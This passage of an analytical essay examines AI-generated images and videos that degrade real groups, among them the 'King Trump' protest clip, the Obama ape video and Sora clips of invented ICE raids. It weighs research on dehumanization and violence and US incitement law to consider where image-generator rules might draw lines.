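# AI-Generated Images That Degrade or Attack Real Groups: Where Generator Rules Draw the Line

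## The images in question and the choices a rule must make

AI image and video generators make a picture or short film from a text request or by editing an existing picture. They became widely available in the second half of 2022, when Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 all opened to the public within about three months. Most of what people make with them is harmless, but some people use them to show a real group as filthy, beaten or turned into animals. A real group here means actual people whom viewers can recognise, such as the marchers at a particular protest or the members of a religion. Often these images are cartoons or fantasies that nobody would take for photographs. The companies that run generators already refuse some requests and must decide whether to refuse these too.

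### The "King Trump" video

A well-known example is a video that Donald Trump posted on Truth Social, his own social network, on the evening of 18 October 2025. That day, protesters had held "No Kings" rallies in all 50 US states against what they regard as his abuse of presidential power, and the organisers put the turnout at nearly seven million. DePaolo reports in *Trump Posts Bizarre AI Video in Which He Airdrops Feces* that the video lasts 19 seconds. It shows Trump in a crown, flying a fighter jet marked "King Trump" over New York and dropping a large amount of brown sludge, apparently excrement, on people marching in the streets. The soundtrack is Kenny Loggins's "Danger Zone", from *Top Gun*.

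The marchers are mostly synthetic, but one is Harry Sisson, a 23-year-old Democratic influencer with millions of followers. The video's maker used footage Sisson had posted from the New York march, so the clip shows sludge landing on a real person.

Trump did not make the video. A watermark credits the X account @XERIAS_X, according to Axios' *Trump posts fake video in "KING TRUMP" jet*. That account had already posted the video with the caption "President Trump makes a brief appearance at the No Kings protest", according to Liputan6, an Indonesian news site. Trump shared it without comment, according to TheWrap's *Donald Trump Shares AI-Generated Video of Himself Dropping Feces*. By then he had posted dozens of AI videos in nine months, by an NBC News count reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms linked to AI.

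Trump's staff and allies treated the clip as a joke. Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025) reported that Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, wrote on X that Trump was "Sh--ing all over these No Kings losers" and added a laughing emoji. The right-leaning Washington Examiner's *Trump posts AI video of himself showering protesters with brown liquid* reported that the White House's Rapid Response 47 account reposted a muted version with more laughing emojis, and described the clip as a way to troll people who think Trump is a dictator. Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, said that Trump was "using satire to make a point" and "not calling for the murder of his political opponents".

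Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, asked why a president would post a picture of excrement falling on American cities. Critics described in TRT World's *Trump faces backlash after posting AI-generated video showing him targeting US protesters* (2025) found the clip childish, and some thought it showed contempt for people exercising their right to protest. Loggins objected to the use of the song. In WBUR's *Harry Sisson on appearing in AI video shared by Trump* (2025), Sisson spoke of "pure disbelief" and said a president should meet a higher standard than the internet trolls who post similar things.

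Two days after Trump's post, Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, replied in kind with an AI video of excrement falling on Johnson's head and the message "Just using social media and satire Mr Speaker", according to The Independent's *Democrat posts video of poop on Mike Johnson's head*.

### Four choices

Anyone who writes a rule for such images must take a position on who the target is, what happens to the target in the image, how unreal the image looks, and what people use it for.

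The two excrement videos are useful for testing how much the target matters, because the act and the joke are nearly the same in both. Moskowitz's video targets one powerful official, Johnson. The "King Trump" clip shows a crowd of private citizens and Sisson, who is arguably a public figure but holds no office. Anyone who finds the second clip worse must think either that private people deserve more protection than politicians or that a president's mockery weighs more than a congressman's. The marchers are also united by an opinion, not by a trait such as race, religion, sex or disability. Laws and company rules tend to define protected groups by a list of such traits, and political groups are usually not on it. A rule limited to that list would not protect the marchers, however foul the image.

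Johnson's defence depends on a distinction between injury and insult. The clip degrades the marchers by showing them as filthy, ridiculous and helpless, but it does not show them physically harmed. A rule about degradation would therefore catch it where a rule about violence would not. But whoever wrote a degradation rule would also have to address mud, custard pies and the pig-faced politicians of ordinary newspaper caricature, and it is hard to see how the excrement in the clip differs from these in principle.

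The third matter is realism. Viewers can see that a stylized image of a crowned president bombing Times Square with sewage does not record a real event. Many images are harder to place. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a lawyer and activist arrested at a protest against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports migrants. The White House had altered the picture to make Armstrong appear darker-skinned and visibly sobbing. A spokesman answered complaints with "The memes will continue." David Rand of Cornell University, quoted in Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), thought that the word "meme" looked like an attempt to present the altered picture as a joke. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people who live online recognise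 such an image as a meme at once, while their grandparents may not, because it looks real. How realistic an image seems therefore depends partly on the audience, so a rule that exempts obvious fantasy has to specify which viewers the fantasy must be obvious to.

Use is the hardest of the four to pin down, since the person who posts an image can change it with a sentence. In October 2025 Vice President JD Vance defended AI images of Democratic leaders in sombreros from President Trump's account by saying "The president's joking", according to NOTUS's *Trump Posts Bizarre AI Video of Himself Bombing 'No Kings' Protesters*. In September 2026 Trump posted a stylized AI video of an imaginary attack on Kharg Island, through which Iran exports much of its oil. PBS reported that Vance told reporters the president was "sending a message to the Iranians".

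### Why a label does not settle it

Public worry about AI images has mostly concerned deepfakes, realistic fabrications that present an invented event as real. A label is a sensible remedy for deepfakes because viewers who know the event never happened are no longer deceived. Sisson's complaint is about an insult. Nobody believes that a jet dropped sewage on Times Square, so an "AI-generated" label on the clip would tell viewers what they already know and would not lessen the insult.

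*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. They included fact-checkers, journalists and officials in both places, as well as consultants and influencers who make political content in India. The paper classifies AI depictions of candidates by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the depiction is promotional or derogatory. The word "deepfake" fits only hidden, derogatory depictions, which the interviewees had expected to be the most common kind, but they weren't. Indian creators often made the use of AI obvious on purpose, to lower their legal and reputational risk. The study covers only two countries and relies on what people were willing to tell an interviewer, but the incentive it describes is easy to recognise elsewhere. Making the use of AI obvious protects the creator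 against accusations of lying, but it doesn't protect the person depicted.

Some images both deceive viewers and express contempt for a group. In late 2025 a Facebook account drew huge audiences with videos of invented ICE raids made in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* describes one clip in which an officer steers Latino-looking Walmart employees towards a bus. Many viewers thought another clip, in which a deported woman screams for her baby, was real, and HuffPost found that the comments were mostly approving. "Love ICE ! Get 'em all!" one woman wrote. In other clips from that October, police spray protesters in the face with mace. Futurism's *Manufacturing Brainrot* noted that commenters on such videos mostly seemed not to notice the Sora watermark. Visible marks often fail to alert people that a clip is fake,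 and the German public broadcaster ZDF even aired a watermarked clip of an ICE arrest in a news report. A label that people noticed would probably have stopped some of the cheering, since some commenters thought they were watching an actual arrest, but the people who laughed at the "King Trump" video already knew it was fake.

### Clips aimed at immigration agents

AI-generated videos also target ICE officers. *Flood of AI-generated ICE videos risks undermining trust in real footage* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes more than 200 clips that TruthScan, an AI-detection firm, collected from a single Instagram account. The clips show teachers chasing ICE agents, agents brawling in bars, and New York police arresting agents in the subway. Every clip lasts 10 or 15 seconds, the two lengths that Sora 2 offered, and most carry no watermark. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) traced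 the subway arrests to the same account, @mikewaynedotcom. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the account repeated a handful of themes, including Black pastors confronting agents on church steps and female fruit vendors shouting at agents who grab them, without disclosing that the scenes were AI-made. The German broadcaster DW also debunked clips in which police arrest or beat ICE officers.

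Comparing these clips with the invented raids is a good test of anyone's consistency. The raid clips show agents marching frightened workers to a bus, while these show police marching humiliated agents along a platform. Both sets look like news footage and were made to go viral, but their targets differ. The agents are armed officials of the state, whereas the workers belong to an ethnic group that most lists of protected traits would cover. This difference may seem to justify refusing one set and making the other, and any justification has to rest on it, because the act and the degree of realism are about the same.

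### What a generator can know

The company that runs a generator and the platform that spreads an image have different information about it. A platform such as X, Instagram or Truth Social can examine the finished post, including the picture, caption, account, date, audience size, replies and any complaints. It can also wait and take the post down later. The generator's operator has the words of the request, any picture the user uploaded, and the resulting image. It must decide in seconds, and it cannot recall the file once the user has downloaded it.

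Xerias, who made the "King Trump" video, also claimed responsibility for a video that placed the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama on apes and first circulated in October 2025 (ARY News, *White House removes racist video depicting Obama as apes*). In February 2026, during the first week of Black History Month (WYSU, *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas*, 2026), Trump posted it at the end of a minute-long video about the supposedly rigged 2020 election. The White House press secretary called it a *Lion King* meme and told reporters to "stop the fake outrage", The Daily Beast reported. Members of both parties condemned the post as racist, and the White House deleted it (Barrow and Boak, *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after backlash*, 2026). The White House then blamed a staff member, and Trump declined to apologise.

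An operator in October could have seen two recognisable Black Americans on the bodies of apes, which is one of the oldest racist forms of dehumanization (presenting people as less than fully human), but could not have foreseen that the president's account would post it, the election claims that would accompany it or the month in which it would appear. Anyone who thinks that combination is wrong under every caption can refuse it without knowing the caption. The "King Trump" clip is harder to judge, because much of the objection is that a head of government aimed it at citizens, while the person who made it was a pseudonymous meme-maker. A generator's rule cannot prevent some harm at all, because someone can turn a harmless picture hateful by adding text to it. The rule therefore has to rest mainly on target, act and realism, and on use only as far as the request reveals it.

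### How much of this circulates

Nobody has a good figure for how common these images are. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025) has the largest available sample, made up of 1,326 AI-generated images and videos hostile to Muslims. They were posted in Hindi and English by 297 public accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram between May 2023 and May 2025. The Center chose accounts with large followings that were known for extremist right-wing posts, then read and coded each post by hand. Most of the material fell under four themes: the sexualization of Muslim women, conspiracy stories, dehumanizing rhetoric, and violence made to look attractive. One recurring image was a snake in a skullcap. Posts rose sharply from mid-2024 and peaked in March 2025, when pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio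 Ghibli were widely popular. The Center argues that the soft cartoon look made violent scenes palatable and even funny.

Of the 27.3 million engagements in the headline figure, about 24.5 million are views, nearly all of them on X. Without views, Instagram leads with 1.8 million likes, comments and shares, against roughly 770,000 on X. The platforms had received reports about 187 of the posts, but only one, on X, had come down when the Center wrote up its findings. That is some reason not to assume that platforms will catch whatever generators let through.

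*The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2025) examines material from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, an anonymous forum with almost no moderation. The researchers gathered 900 images from April to July 2024, ran them through an automatic detector, and ended with 66 distinct AI-made pictures. Of these, 19 contained racist elements, 19 were antisemitic and 6 used Nazi imagery, with some pictures in more than one category. Recognisable figures appeared in 46. The sample is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because more than 800 of the 900 images came from an X account that reposts 4chan material and only about 100 came directly from the forum. The shares therefore partly reflect what one account-holder chose to repost.

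Both counts drew on places where hostile images were likely to appear, so they are evidence of what people make but poor evidence of how often they make it. The Indian study also counts only attacks on protected groups, defined by traits such as religion, caste, gender or ethnicity, so it would have excluded a clip of sewage falling on political marchers. Estimating the actual rate would require a random sample of posts or the generator companies' logs of user requests.

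## Whether degrading images lead to violence

Even a reliable count of hostile images would not show how they affect viewers. The most serious claim about these images is that they lead to violence in several steps. An image presents a group as less than human. Viewers absorb the idea and feel less concern for the group's members, so hurting them comes to seem less wrong. A few viewers then commit violence, and many more tolerate it, for instance by approving of a police beating. Each step needs its own evidence, since an image could reduce people's concern for a group without leading anyone to commit violence.

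Adama Dieng, then the United Nations' Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide, said in 2014 that the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide each started with the dehumanization of a specific group, before any killing. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) quote him at the start of *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, which pools earlier research and adds new surveys and an experiment. Psychologists disagree about whether he was right, and part of their disagreement is over what "dehumanization" means.

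### Defining and measuring dehumanization

The psychologist Nick Haslam, in *Dehumanization* (2006), distinguished two forms. In the animalistic form, people deny others the qualities unique to humans and see them as animal-like. In the mechanistic form, they deny others the qualities that make up human nature and see them as objects or automata. Volunteers in earlier research by Haslam's group thought that civility, refinement, moral sensibility, rationality and maturity set humans apart from other species, and that warmth, openness, agency and emotional depth were typical of humans. The video with the Obamas' faces on apes is plainly animalistic, and a cartoon of protesters as wind-up toys would be mechanistic. The "King Trump" clip fits neither form well, because the marchers under the sludge are still recognisably people.

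The best-known measure of dehumanization uses the popular drawing of human evolution in which five silhouettes progress from an ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human. In *The ascent of man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) used the drawing to ask people how evolved they considered the average member of a group to be. Kellogg Insight's *The Danger of Dehumanizing Others* reports that in the first study, 201 Americans moved a slider along the drawing for each of 13 national, ethnic and religious groups. The researchers converted the positions to scores from 0 to 100. Kteily admitted that the metric was provocative and said the aim was to leave no doubt about what people were expressing. Psychologists call this kind of dehumanization blatant, to distinguish it from subtler kinds such as crediting outsiders with fewer complex emotions.

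Kteily and colleagues found that blatant dehumanization strongly predicted support for torture and retaliation, and that it rose immediately after the Boston Marathon bombings and the Woolwich attack in England. Some of the link between dehumanization and violence may therefore exist because violence leads people to dehumanize the people they blame for it.

Landry and colleagues pooled 88 papers and data sets with 128,022 participants. The more people dehumanized a group, the more they supported violence against it, with a correlation of 0.35 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation for disliking the group was only 0.16. When the researchers put both attitudes into one model, dehumanization still predicted support for violence, but dislike no longer did. This comparison probably makes dehumanization look slightly more important than it is, because most of the older studies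 measured dislike with general questions, such as how cold people felt towards a group. In studies that measured racist, sexist or homophobic attitudes instead, the correlation with support for violence was 0.33, nearly as high as for dehumanization.

To deal with this, the team surveyed 3,773 people in or near violent conflicts and asked in detail about contempt, anger, disgust and hatred, and about whether the other group was immoral or stupid. Russians and Ukrainians rated one another, as did Israelis and Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India. Americans rated Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and paedophiles. Dehumanization predicted support for violence in all seven samples, even after accounting for these feelings and beliefs. The link was strongest among Ukrainians rating Russians (a standardized coefficient of 0.40) and weakest among Hindus rating Muslims (0.14). The questions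 described extreme violence. Israelis and Palestinians, for example, rated how far they agreed that their side should kill everyone on the other. The surveys measure only stated support for violence, which Landry and colleagues name as a key limitation because attitudes do not always predict behaviour.

Someone who drags a slider towards the ape may only mean it as an insult, so the researchers went back to the 1,180 people who had given a group a score of 70 or less and asked whether they had meant it. About 59% said they did, in some sense, believe the group was less than human, and 41% said they had been speaking metaphorically. Those who believed it supported violence more strongly, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, than people with the same scores and the same level of dislike who had meant the rating metaphorically. Many people who share a picture of their opponents as rats presumably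 also mean it metaphorically, and on this evidence they are somewhat less inclined to favour violence than people who believe it.

The only experiment in this set tested whether humanizing people reduces support for violence against them. Landry and colleagues showed some of 753 Americans a news article and video testimony in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse about the invasion of Ukraine, and showed the others nothing. Those who saw the material dehumanized Russian soldiers less, and their support for Ukrainian war crimes against these soldiers was 0.59 points lower on a seven-point scale, a small to moderate effect. Humanizing people can evidently reduce support for violence against them. However, the material also reduced every kind of dislike, so the claim that lower dehumanization accounted for most of the drop in support rests on a statistical model, which the researchers acknowledge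 cannot prove the order of events. They chose this design partly because making volunteers more contemptuous is ethically awkward, which is also why experiments that try to increase dehumanization are scarce.

### Ape words, hateful posts and the viewer's concern

*Not Yet Human* (2008), by Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues, reports one of those scarce experiments, which tested approval of police violence among 115 White male students at Pennsylvania State University. The researchers flashed words on a screen too briefly for the students to notice. Some students got words for apes, such as "gorilla" and "chimp", and others got words for big cats. All then saw a mug shot that showed a suspect as either Black or White, and watched a two-minute video of several police officers violently subduing him. The students rated how justified the beating was, from 1 to 7.

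Among students who thought the suspect was Black, the average rating was 3.88 after ape words and 2.90 after big-cat words. Among those who thought he was White, the averages were 2.86 and 3.13, which was not a reliable difference. Big cats were a useful control because people in a pre-test had linked them more strongly than apes to both violence and Africa, so neither association alone can explain the result. The students' unconscious bias against Black people, which the researchers had measured at least a day earlier, did not explain it either.

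In a separate study in the same paper, only 9% of students said they knew the stereotype of Black people as apelike. About as many (6%) claimed to know a nonexistent stereotype, that Black people like to whisper. If the association affects people who have never knowingly encountered it, a viewer who sees only a silly *Lion King* joke in the Obama video might still respond to the older stereotype.

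The experiment was small, with about 29 students for each combination of words and suspect, and all the students were young White men at one university. It used words rather than images and measured approval minutes after the exposure. Goff and colleagues also examined newspaper coverage of 153 defendants in Philadelphia who were eligible for the death penalty. Articles about Black defendants contained more ape-related words, and the state was more likely to execute defendants described this way. *The essence of innocence*, a 2014 follow-up, reported that the association between Black people and apes predicted actual racial disparities in police violence towards children. That finding is valuable because it concerns what police officers did, while most of this research records opinions, but it is also a correlation.

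Goff's students saw the ape words in a single sitting, but people who follow hostile accounts see such material daily. In *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) propose that frequent exposure makes hate speech seem less offensive to people, who then think less of its victims and keep a greater distance from them.

Their first survey covered 1,007 Polish adults. According to The Journalist's Resource, respondents rated the offensiveness of six examples, reported how often they came across hate speech, and said whether they would accept a member of the minorities in question as a neighbour, co-worker or relative. People who met hate speech often were less upset by it, and those who were less upset were more prejudiced. A second survey, of 682 people aged 16 to 18, concerned refugees. The International Business Times reports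 that heavier exposure was associated with more prejudice and with support for radical anti-immigrant policies.

A survey cannot rule out that prejudiced people spend more time where hate speech is common, so Soral and colleagues also ran an experiment. In it, 76 students read pages from discussion forums, believing they were judging the design. The sample was small, and the study measured prejudice but not violence.

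The same research group used brain scans to look directly for the loss of concern. According to PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study reveals hate speech dulls brain's empathy responses* (2023), exposure to hate speech weakened the brain's response to other people's pain. The participants were few, young and similar in education and politics, so the result needs repeating with a broader group. Still, the study addresses the loss of concern, the middle step in the chain, which most other studies assume.

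If desensitization is the mechanism, the number of images matters more than how offensive any one image is. The Indian accounts that posted hundreds of AI images of Muslims over two years would then fit the theory better than a single presidential post, however many people saw it. Generators increase the number by making each image nearly free to produce. Their operators see requests one at a time, so they can't easily notice the total.

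### Propaganda and mass killing

Mass killing can be studied through historical cases but not in a laboratory. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) analysed Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945.

According to J. Weekly, the texts came from a translated archive that Randall Bytwerk maintains at Calvin University in Michigan. The researchers used software to study the language. In the years before the Holocaust, propagandists described Jews as having less and less capacity for human mental experience. After the killing began, they described Jews as more able to plan and intend. The researchers suspect that the propagandists had shifted to demonizing Jews as clever beings with a subhuman moral character.

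The researchers call their results suggestive. Much of the propaganda did not survive the war, and more of it has no English translation. Landry told Newsweek (2022) that the gap was worst for the years before Hitler took power. What propagandists wrote is also weak evidence of what readers came to believe, and weaker evidence of why anyone killed.

The Rwandan genocide of 1994 allows a better test. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station with ties to the hardliners who organised the killing, called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Its signal reached some villages but not others, largely because of hills. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages with and without reception, measuring participation by later prosecutions. He attributed roughly 10% of the overall violence, or about 51,000 perpetrators, to the station.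 Militia violence also rose in villages next to those with reception, and these spillovers accounted for more militia violence than the direct effects did. If propaganda spreads through neighbours, laboratory studies that test viewers one by one will miss much of its influence.

The political scientist Scott Straus, in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), had already disputed the popular view that RTLM drove the genocide. Straus examined who could hear the station, when the violence started relative to the broadcasts, and what the presenters said, and interviewed perpetrators, concluding that radio was not a primary cause and had effects only within a wider context of violence. In a 2019 version of the article, Straus accepted that broadcasts had instigated certain attacks, particularly in and around the capital.

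A later critique, described by the American free-speech group FIRE, questions whether the broadcasts contributed meaningfully. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is based on where people could receive RTLM, which may be a poor guide to who listened. *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, published on the political science site Good Authority, argues that the estimate and Straus's argument could both be right, since an average effect across villages does not show whether radio would have had any effect in peacetime.

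I find no conflict between a tenth of the violence and Straus's claim that radio was not the main cause.

By Yanagizawa-Drott's figures, about nine-tenths of the violence would have happened without the station. Aliza Luft and Daniel Solomon, as summarised by The Society Pages, add that some Hutus heard the calls to exterminate "cockroaches" and refused to kill, or saved Tutsis. RTLM also not only insulted its targets but called for their deaths, during a civil war and while militias were already killing.

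### The argument that cruelty needs a human victim

Some scholars reject the theory's basic premise. In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019), Harriet Over, a psychologist at the University of York, doubts that people who call others rats think of them as anything like rats. She points out that comparisons with animals can also flatter. Richard I was "Lionheart", Chicago's basketball players are Bulls, and American revolutionaries portrayed themselves as a rattlesnake, although Rwandan propagandists used snakes to vilify Tutsis. Propagandists also mix animal insults with accusations that make sense only against humans. Hermann Esser's *The Jewish World Plague* (1939), which J. Weekly quoted as an example of the dehumanizing language in Landry's archive, calls Jews weeds and parasites, but also swindlers and thieves.

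Over also objects to the laboratory work. Goff's students may have associated Black people with apes without seeing any likeness, just as a rat that learns to connect a grey square with food does not try to eat the square. Haslam's list of human qualities depends on the question he asked. Over predicts that if he had asked how humans differ from angels, volunteers would have named greed, jealousy and spite, which people readily attribute to groups they hate. Some neuroscientists infer from brain scans that observers overlook the minds of drug addicts, yet the same observers condemn addicts as greedy and lacking in self-control, which are judgements about their minds. A lower place on the ladder does not always bring danger either. Parents adore their babies without thinking them rational or refined, and the British public gives more to its main animal-welfare charity than to its best-known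 charity for homeless people.

Over adopts a related point about cruelty from the philosopher Kate Manne. People kill rats, but they don't force rats to watch other rats die, or execute one in public as a warning to the rest. Torturers and lynch mobs did such things to human beings, and their acts make sense only if they knew that their victims could feel shame and understand a threat. The psychologist Paul Bloom holds that an animal insult gets its force from the target being a person. On this view, the "King Trump" clip treats the marchers as entirely human, since the joke of dropping sewage on them depends on their being able to feel humiliated.

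Over still thinks that animal comparisons can be dangerous. A propagandist who keeps pairing a group with lice teaches an audience to find the group disgusting, and "louse" is an efficient insult because it conveys threat, contamination and low status at once. Comparing people to oxen suggests enslaving them, and comparing them to cockroaches suggests exterminating them. But words such as "enemy" and "traitor" can have a similar effect without comparing anyone to an animal, so the damage comes from the hostile message, whatever form it takes.

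Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested part of this in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. They distinguished harming people for gain, with no particular wish to hurt them, from harming people in the belief that they deserve it. They defined dehumanization narrowly, as failing to recognise that the victim can plan, feel pain and have emotions such as love and anger.

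In a survey of 187 people, those who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments, with a correlation of 0.39. Approval of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers was unrelated to how much of a mind people saw in them. A second survey, of 101 people, found a similar pattern for drone strikes. People who saw Iraqi civilians as less human approved more of the strikes when the question stressed civilian deaths, but seeing ISIS terrorists as less human was unrelated to approval when the question stressed terrorist deaths.

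In the next experiment, 363 people imagined breaking a stranger's thumb. Some read that they would receive two million dollars for it, and others that the stranger lured poor young women into prostitution. Half of each group read that he was John, aged 29, ambitious, imaginative and insecure, and the other half read only that he was a man. People were more willing to hurt the anonymous man than John for money (4.64 versus 3.90 on the rating scale), but about equally willing to hurt either as punishment. The difference between these two effects is the most important comparison, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.086). Leaving out a man's name and character is also a much milder form of dehumanization than drawing him as an ape. The remaining two experiments tested whether imagining violence changes how human the victim seems. People who imagined hurting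 a stranger for money came to see him as less human, while people who imagined punishing someone with few human qualities came to see him as more human.

### How the theory's defenders reply

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accuse Over of attacking a straw man. They say dehumanization is a matter of degree, so a person can see others as somewhat less human without mistaking them for another species. That answers the point about thieves and traitors fairly well, since an audience can think a group both criminal and less than fully human. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, also think Over exaggerates the claims, but they welcome the questions raised by Over's proposals for new research.

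Fincher and fellow psychologists objected that Rai's team had defined dehumanization too narrowly, ignoring broader kinds that might matter for morally motivated violence. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) answered that a precise definition was a strength, and noted that their critics did not dispute the findings.

Landry and colleagues (2025) argue that the two sides of that disagreement have been studying different things. A person can fully recognise that enemies plan, scheme and suffer, and still believe that they are subhuman. Calling a group irredeemably depraved might even make violence against it look like a duty. The pooled studies offer some support for this, because the link between blatant dehumanization and support for violence was strongest for wartime enemies and people who had broken moral rules, the targets for whom Rai's account predicts no link.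 The shift in Nazi propaganda towards portraying Jews as clever and scheming is also consistent with the argument. Landry's results make it hard to maintain that blatant dehumanization is just another name for dislike. They do less to answer Over's suggestion that a propagandist could get the same result with "traitor" as with "rat", because the surveys measured what respondents already thought and did not compare kinds of propaganda.

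### From rats and radio to a picture of protesters

None of these studies showed people a mocking picture of protesters. Goff's students saw words, Soral's participants read forum posts, and Rwandans listened to the radio. The targets were mostly ethnic or religious groups, foreign soldiers or criminals. *AnimalFarm* (2026) does cover AI-made pictures of groups as animals, and connects them to Nazi drawings of Jews as rats and octopuses. It argues that a scene built on a recognisable stereotype stays hateful whether it shows people or animals. However, it tests image generators and the software that detects hateful pictures, so it offers no evidence about how viewers respond.

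In *Imagined otherness fuels blatant dehumanization of outgroups*, van Loon, Goldberg and Srivastava (2024) report two studies of why Republicans and Democrats blatantly dehumanize each other. They propose that people do this when they conclude that the other side's typical member understands something important, such as what America is, in a way most humans do not. If so, political marchers can be blatantly dehumanized even though they share no race or religion.

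*Mind the Gap*, a survey experiment on political violence in the United States, varied the party of the victims. About 19% of respondents rated such violence as justified to some degree. Ratings rose when the victims belonged to the other party and fell when they belonged to the respondent's own, although the averages stayed below the midpoint of the scale. The party label alone produced this difference, without a degrading picture. An image of filthy or ridiculous marchers would therefore reach people whose sympathy already depends on party, and how much it would add to their support for violence is unknown.

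The evidence applies most directly to images like the Obama video, which uses the same animal and racial group as Goff's experiment and shows openly what was only implied in the experiment, so it is reasonable to worry that such images make some viewers more willing to excuse police violence. The evidence is less direct for the Indian collection's images of snakes in skullcaps. It consists of Soral's findings on repeated exposure and Landry's surveys, in which the link between dehumanization and support for violence was weakest among Hindus rating Muslims.

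There is much less evidence that the "King Trump" clip could lead to violence. It doesn't turn anyone into an animal or a machine, and there is no established association between No Kings marchers and excrement that a brief glimpse could activate. It might still do harm in the way Over describes, by pairing a group with something disgusting until people think worse of it. In Landry's experiment, intense emotions such as disgust and hatred contributed to support for war crimes separately from dehumanization. A disgusting image might therefore make violence against marchers a little more acceptable without dehumanizing them in Haslam's sense. That is a guess from research on Russian soldiers, and the clip's comic treatment could weaken or strengthen any effect. The insult to the marchers' dignity is a stronger argument for generators refusing the clip than any prediction of violence.

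Rai's results also point to images that a rule against animal comparisons would miss. In the AI clips of police macing protesters or beating immigration agents, the victims look fully human, and a viewer who enjoys the scene probably thinks they deserve it. In Rai's experiments, support for punishment seen as deserved did not depend on seeing the victim as less than human.

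## American law on incitement and threats

The research on dehumanization describes how hostile pictures gradually make violence against a group seem more acceptable. American law gives that effect almost no weight. The First Amendment bars government from punishing speech for its content, except in a few narrow categories. For pictures of violence, the most important are incitement, which concerns what an audience is about to do, and true threats, which concern what the target has reason to fear from the speaker. These doctrines limit when the state can prosecute, or a victim can sue, the people who make and post such pictures, but a private company remains free to decline to draw a lawful one.

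### Incitement

The modern test for incitement comes from the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film a rally. The film showed 12 hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. In a speech, Brandenburg warned that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing the white race, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The justices reversed the conviction because the law punished mere advocacy. They held that a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only where it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

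To convict someone of incitement, a prosecutor has to prove that the speech was "directed to" producing "lawless action" that was both imminent and likely. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court read "directed to" as requiring specific intent, presumably meaning that the speaker wanted the disorder or knew it would follow. Somebody who rouses a mob by accident is therefore not guilty. "Lawless action" means a crime, so urging people to despise or laugh at a group does not count. The likelihood requirement protects speakers whom nobody is likely to obey.

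The Supreme Court's *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows how strictly the justices read "imminent". In May 1970, 100 to 150 antiwar demonstrators blocked a street at Indiana University, and the sheriff and his deputies walked up it to clear them. As the sheriff passed, Gregory Hess, who was standing off the street, said loudly that "we'll take the fucking street later", or possibly "again". Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct because it found that he meant to stir up the crowd and was likely to succeed. The Supreme Court majority thought that at worst he had advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time", and that since he had addressed nobody in particular, he had not advocated any action in the normal sense. Justice Rehnquist, joined by two colleagues, dissented and accused the majority of replacing the Indiana courts' version of events with its own. A man who says this loudly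 to a crowd that police have just pushed off a street may well be telling it to go back.

*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) went further, because the speaker did talk about hurting people. In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began a boycott of white merchants. Watchers outside the stores noted the names of Black customers, and organisers read them aloud in church and printed them in a newspaper. Charles Evers, a field secretary of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, told a crowd in 1969 that "we're gonna break your damn neck" if they went into the boycotted stores. *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists*, a 2002 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recounts the violence around the boycott. People fired birdshot at two houses, threw a brick through a windshield and damaged a flower garden, and six other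 incidents were arguably unlawful. Mississippi's courts held each of 92 defendants liable for all the merchants' losses.

The Supreme Court reversed, holding that merchants could recover only losses caused by unlawful conduct, and only from people who had committed, incited or authorised it. Evers was entitled to make emotional appeals, and almost all the violence of 1966 had come weeks or months after his first speech. No finding linked any violence to the speeches of 1969.

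The justices explained in Counterman that incitement requires a demanding showing of intent because it is "a hair's-breadth away" from political advocacy, especially from protest against the government. In the early twentieth century, the Court let states imprison people for advocacy alone. The intent requirement makes such prosecutions harder.

AI-generated images will rarely meet the incitement test, because they usually reach people one by one, at home, over days, and few of those viewers are near the group shown. The Rwandan station RTLM, which called for the killing of Tutsis while militias were already killing them, is the kind of case the test is meant to cover. A degrading cartoon that gradually makes its viewers more callous falls outside it, even if the research on desensitization is right.

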